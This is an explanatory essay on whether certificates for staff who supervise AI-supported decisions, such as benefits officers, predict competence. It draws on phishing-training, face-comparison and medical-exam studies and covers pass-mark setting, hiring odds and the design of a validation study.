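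### Phishing lessons at a hospital system

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send staff harmless imitations to see who clicks. These imitations are much like seeded errors at work, because they are fairly rare and arrive unannounced while staff have other tasks to attend to.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, who were sent ten different simulated phishing emails over eight months. In earlier studies, mostly with students in laboratories, people who had been trained did better on security quizzes and at picking out phishing messages from a set. The gains on quizzes faded within four or five months.

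All employees at the hospital system had to complete security training with quizzes every year. How recently they had completed it was not significantly related to whether they clicked, which gives little support for treating a recent course certificate as a sign of careful behaviour. Because everyone had to take the training, the study can't show how people without any training would have behaved.

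A second part of the study tested lessons that appeared when someone clicked. The researchers randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page. The lessons reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, partly because few people studied them. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. People who finished interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click on a later imitation, but people who finish lessons may be more careful to begin with.

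The study also gives a reason to distrust a single passed test. Avoiding one imitation message did not strongly predict avoiding the next, and over 56% of employees clicked at least once. Click rates depended heavily on the message, ranging from 1–2% of recipients for some to more than 30% for others. An officer who finds the one planted error in a short test may have passed only because that error was easy to spot.

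An officer checking a claim spends ten minutes on the file and knows that judging it is her job, so careful habits learned for an exam may carry over better to claims than to email. Ho and colleagues also counted only clicks, so an employee who ignored every message would have had a perfect score. Similarly, an officer who overrides everything catches every AI error.

### Courses for people who compare faces

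Face comparison is closer to supervising AI, since staff often judge matches that software has suggested. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, describe an earlier study in which passport officers looked for a person among faces that recognition software had selected. The officers were wrong in more than half of their decisions, as often as untrained novices.

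Many organisations treat attending a course as evidence that someone can compare faces competently. Towler and colleagues tested four such courses by measuring accuracy before and after. Two one-hour online courses did not make students more accurate. A half-day course did not improve the accuracy of 204 staff at an Australian government agency, who had done this work for seven years on average. Yet 93% of those staff believed the course had made them more accurate, compared with 31% of a control group who had taken a course on resolving conflicts.

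A three-day course for a British police service did somewhat better. Its 32 trainees improved on a standard test with good photographs. They did not improve significantly on a test that resembled their real cases and used poor images such as CCTV stills. After the course they got 72% correct on that test, and students in the control group got 71%. The poor images may have contained too little detail for the method the trainees had learned. But an agency that tested them only on good photographs would have concluded that the course had prepared them for work.

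These results undermine certificates awarded for attendance. If a course doesn't change accuracy, certificate holders will be no more accurate than they were before. They may also be more confident, which could make them less willing to refer a doubtful match to a colleague.

Some short training may still work. UNSW's *The six-minute training hack that can improve face recognition skills* (2021) describes a later, much shorter exercise from Towler's group. Trainees' opinions were again a poor way to compare methods, since 70% of those taught to look at ears and facial marks thought they had improved, as did 65% of those taught to look at face shape and mouth.

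Besides better training, Towler and colleagues recommend recruiting people with a natural aptitude for comparing faces. Employers need a test to find them, and that test can be useful even if nobody learns anything from taking it.

### Doctors' exams and their patients

The best evidence that exams can predict performance at work comes from medicine. Margolis and colleagues cite a 2002 study of heart attack patients by Norcini and colleagues. Patients whose internist or cardiologist was board certified had 19% lower mortality than patients whose doctor was not. For example, if 100 in every 1,000 patients of uncertified doctors died, about 81 in every 1,000 patients of certified doctors would die.

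Doctors' exam scores also predict the quality of their care. Patients of internists who scored in the top quarter had 17% higher odds of receiving diabetes care that followed the guidelines than patients of those in the bottom quarter. In Quebec, doctors' scores on licensing and certification exams were related to the quality of their preventive care and disease management four to seven years later.

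Like AI certificates, these exams mostly test knowledge and judgement in an artificial setting, and they leave out much that patients need, such as good communication. They still predict something about care, so a written format does not by itself make an AI exam worthless.

Several differences probably explain why doctors' exams do better than the phishing and face-comparison courses:

- **Candidates can fail.** A doctor has to pass an independent exam, while staff on the face-comparison courses qualified by attending.
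- **The exam covers the job itself.** A cardiologist answers questions about heart disease and then treats it. An officer who passes a general AI exam has answered few questions, if any, about unemployment benefit.
- **The exam follows long training.** Specialists complete years of supervised work before they sit it, so certification also identifies people who have had that experience.
- **Hospitals record what happens to patients.** Researchers can detect a modest relationship across many doctors. A benefits agency seldom learns which refusals were wrong.

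The last difference affects only whether researchers can detect a relationship. An AI certificate could predict good supervision even if no one had the data to show it.

The medical evidence is limited because certified doctors may work in better hospitals or see healthier patients, and researchers can only partly adjust for this. Kane gives such correlations little weight because the measure of performance needs its own validity argument. Mortality is a good measure of a hospital's results but a rough measure of a single doctor's knowledge. Two of the review's three authors also work for the NBME and the American Board of Internal Medicine, which run medical exams.

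These studies also don't show that taking the exam makes a doctor better, since a score can predict performance without improving it. An agency choosing between two applicants needs only a certificate that predicts good supervision, but to decide whether to send its current staff on the course, it needs evidence that the course improves them.

### Where the pass mark falls

Ability to supervise comes in degrees, so any pass mark is partly a judgement about how much is enough. Some published marks are not based on that judgement. According to Verí, the short AICOS test of AI knowledge has cut points at 4 and 11 out of 12, which correspond to the 15th and 85th percentiles of German-speaking adults. An officer who scores above the upper mark knows more about AI than most people but may not know enough to supervise a benefits system. Verí concludes that the evidence he reviewed does not validate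 any pass mark for the workplace.

Certifying bodies often set pass marks with a method named after the psychologist William Angoff. Experts imagine a person who is only just competent and estimate the chance that this person would get each task right. The pass mark is the sum of their average estimates. Suppose an exam for benefits officers has 20 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones. If the experts think a barely competent officer would override 70% of the wrong ones and accept 90% of the right ones, the pass marks are 14 out of 20 for the wrong recommendations and 18 out of 20 for the right ones.

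The examiner should keep the two marks separate. They add up to 32 out of 40, a total an officer could reach by accepting all 20 right recommendations and overriding only 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

Even with a sensible pass mark, some candidates will wrongly pass or fail. An officer who catches 60% of errors in the long run has a 25% chance of reaching a pass mark of 14 out of 20, and a 44% chance of reaching it at least once in two attempts. An officer who catches 80% will miss the mark on 9% of attempts. As Margolis and colleagues point out, the certifying body knows that it has made such mistakes but can't tell which candidates were affected.

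Kane has a good answer to this objection, at least for licences. In The Bar Examiner, he argues that a licensing exam tests abilities that are necessary for good practice but do not guarantee it. A lawyer who doesn't know contract law puts clients at risk, although knowing it doesn't make a lawyer a good negotiator. On this view, failing the exam is stronger evidence of incompetence than passing it is of competence. The licensing body should also avoid setting the pass mark too high, since mastery beyond the necessary level may not improve a lawyer's work.

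The defence applies to an AI certificate only if the exam tests something essential to a supervisor's job. An exam on the benefit rules and on how the agency's system fails would probably meet that condition, but an exam mainly on AI vocabulary would not.

### What a correlation means for a hiring decision

Suppose researchers did find a correlation between exam scores and supervision at work. An employer would still have to translate it into a decision about applicants. Assume that half of all candidates pass and half are competent, and that exam scores and ability at work together follow the usual two-dimensional bell curve. If the correlation is *r*, the chance that someone who passes is competent is

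½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ *π*

with the arcsine in radians. For *r* = .3, the arcsine is about 0.305, and dividing by *π* gives 0.097. The chance is therefore about 60%.

| Correlation | Competent, among those who pass | Competent, among those who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| .1 | 53% | 47% |
| .3 | 60% | 40% |
| .5 | 67% | 33% |
| .7 | 75% | 25% |
| .95 | 90% | 10% |

If the correlation between holding the certificate and being competent is .3, an agency that hires ten officers with the certificate can expect six to be competent, compared with five if it chose ten at random. That is a real gain, particularly if checking the certificate costs nothing. But letting all ten sign decisions without further tests would be unwise, because the agency can expect four of them not to be competent.

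Rejecting everyone without the certificate also excludes competent applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are competent, and 20 of those 50 fail the exam. An agency with many applicants may accept losing those 20, but one that struggles to recruit could turn away an officer it needs who has twenty years' experience.

The result also depends on how many candidates are already competent. If 20% are competent and half of all candidates still pass, a correlation of .3 means about 27% of those who pass are competent. If 80% of candidates are competent, about 87% of those who pass are. A course provider could then truthfully advertise that 87% of its certificate holders supervise well, although 80% of hires would do so if employers ignored the certificate. Employers should therefore ask how well people without the certificate supervise.

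These correlations are only illustrations. The true correlation for an AI certificate could be close to zero, or above .3 if the exam is built from real claim files.

### A study that would settle the matter

Kane thought it was hardly feasible to test how well a bar exam predicts a lawyer's work, partly because people who fail never practise. AI certificates don't have this problem. Employers let people without a certificate supervise AI-supported decisions, so researchers can compare these people with certificate holders.

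A good study could recruit about 130 benefits officers who don't hold the certificate, from several agencies that use the same AI system. The researchers would randomly choose half to take the course straight away, while the others would wait until the end of the study. Once the first group had finished the course, all the officers would sit the exam, but their managers would not see the results, so those who failed would continue to supervise. Comparing the two groups would show whether the course improves supervision, and comparing officers with high and low scores within each group would show whether the exam predicts it.

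Over the following year, the researchers would add 40 files to each officer's ordinary queue. These would be old claims with new names, so no real claimant could lose money, and experts would already have established the right decision in each. Half the files would contain a wrong recommendation and half a right one, including some right ones that look wrong, so that the study could count both how often officers accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones. The 20 extra wrong recommendations would hardly change how often an officer sees one if she already sees about 200 a year.

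Because some phishing messages fooled far more people than others, each officer should receive a random selection from a common pool of files. The researchers should count referrals separately from overrides, and record the length of the queue each time and whether the officer had the authority to override.

With perfect measurement, a study needs about 85 officers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .3. But twenty errors per officer give only a rough estimate of each officer's hit rate. If true hit rates average 60% and typically differ from that by 15 percentage points, this measurement error reduces a correlation of .3 to about .25, and the study needs nearly 130 officers. At ten minutes a file, the added files would take about 870 hours of officers' time in total, plus the experts' preparation time.

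With 130 officers, an observed correlation of .25 would be compatible with a true value from about .08 to .40. That range would be enough to reject the view that the certificate predicts nothing, but too wide to set a pass mark.

The researchers should also give the officers a short test on the benefit rules and record their years of experience. If these predict the quality of supervision as well as the exam does, an agency could save the exam fee. Ideally, the supplier would update the AI model halfway through the year. If exam scores predicted performance before the update but not after, the certifying body would have evidence for when its certificate should expire.
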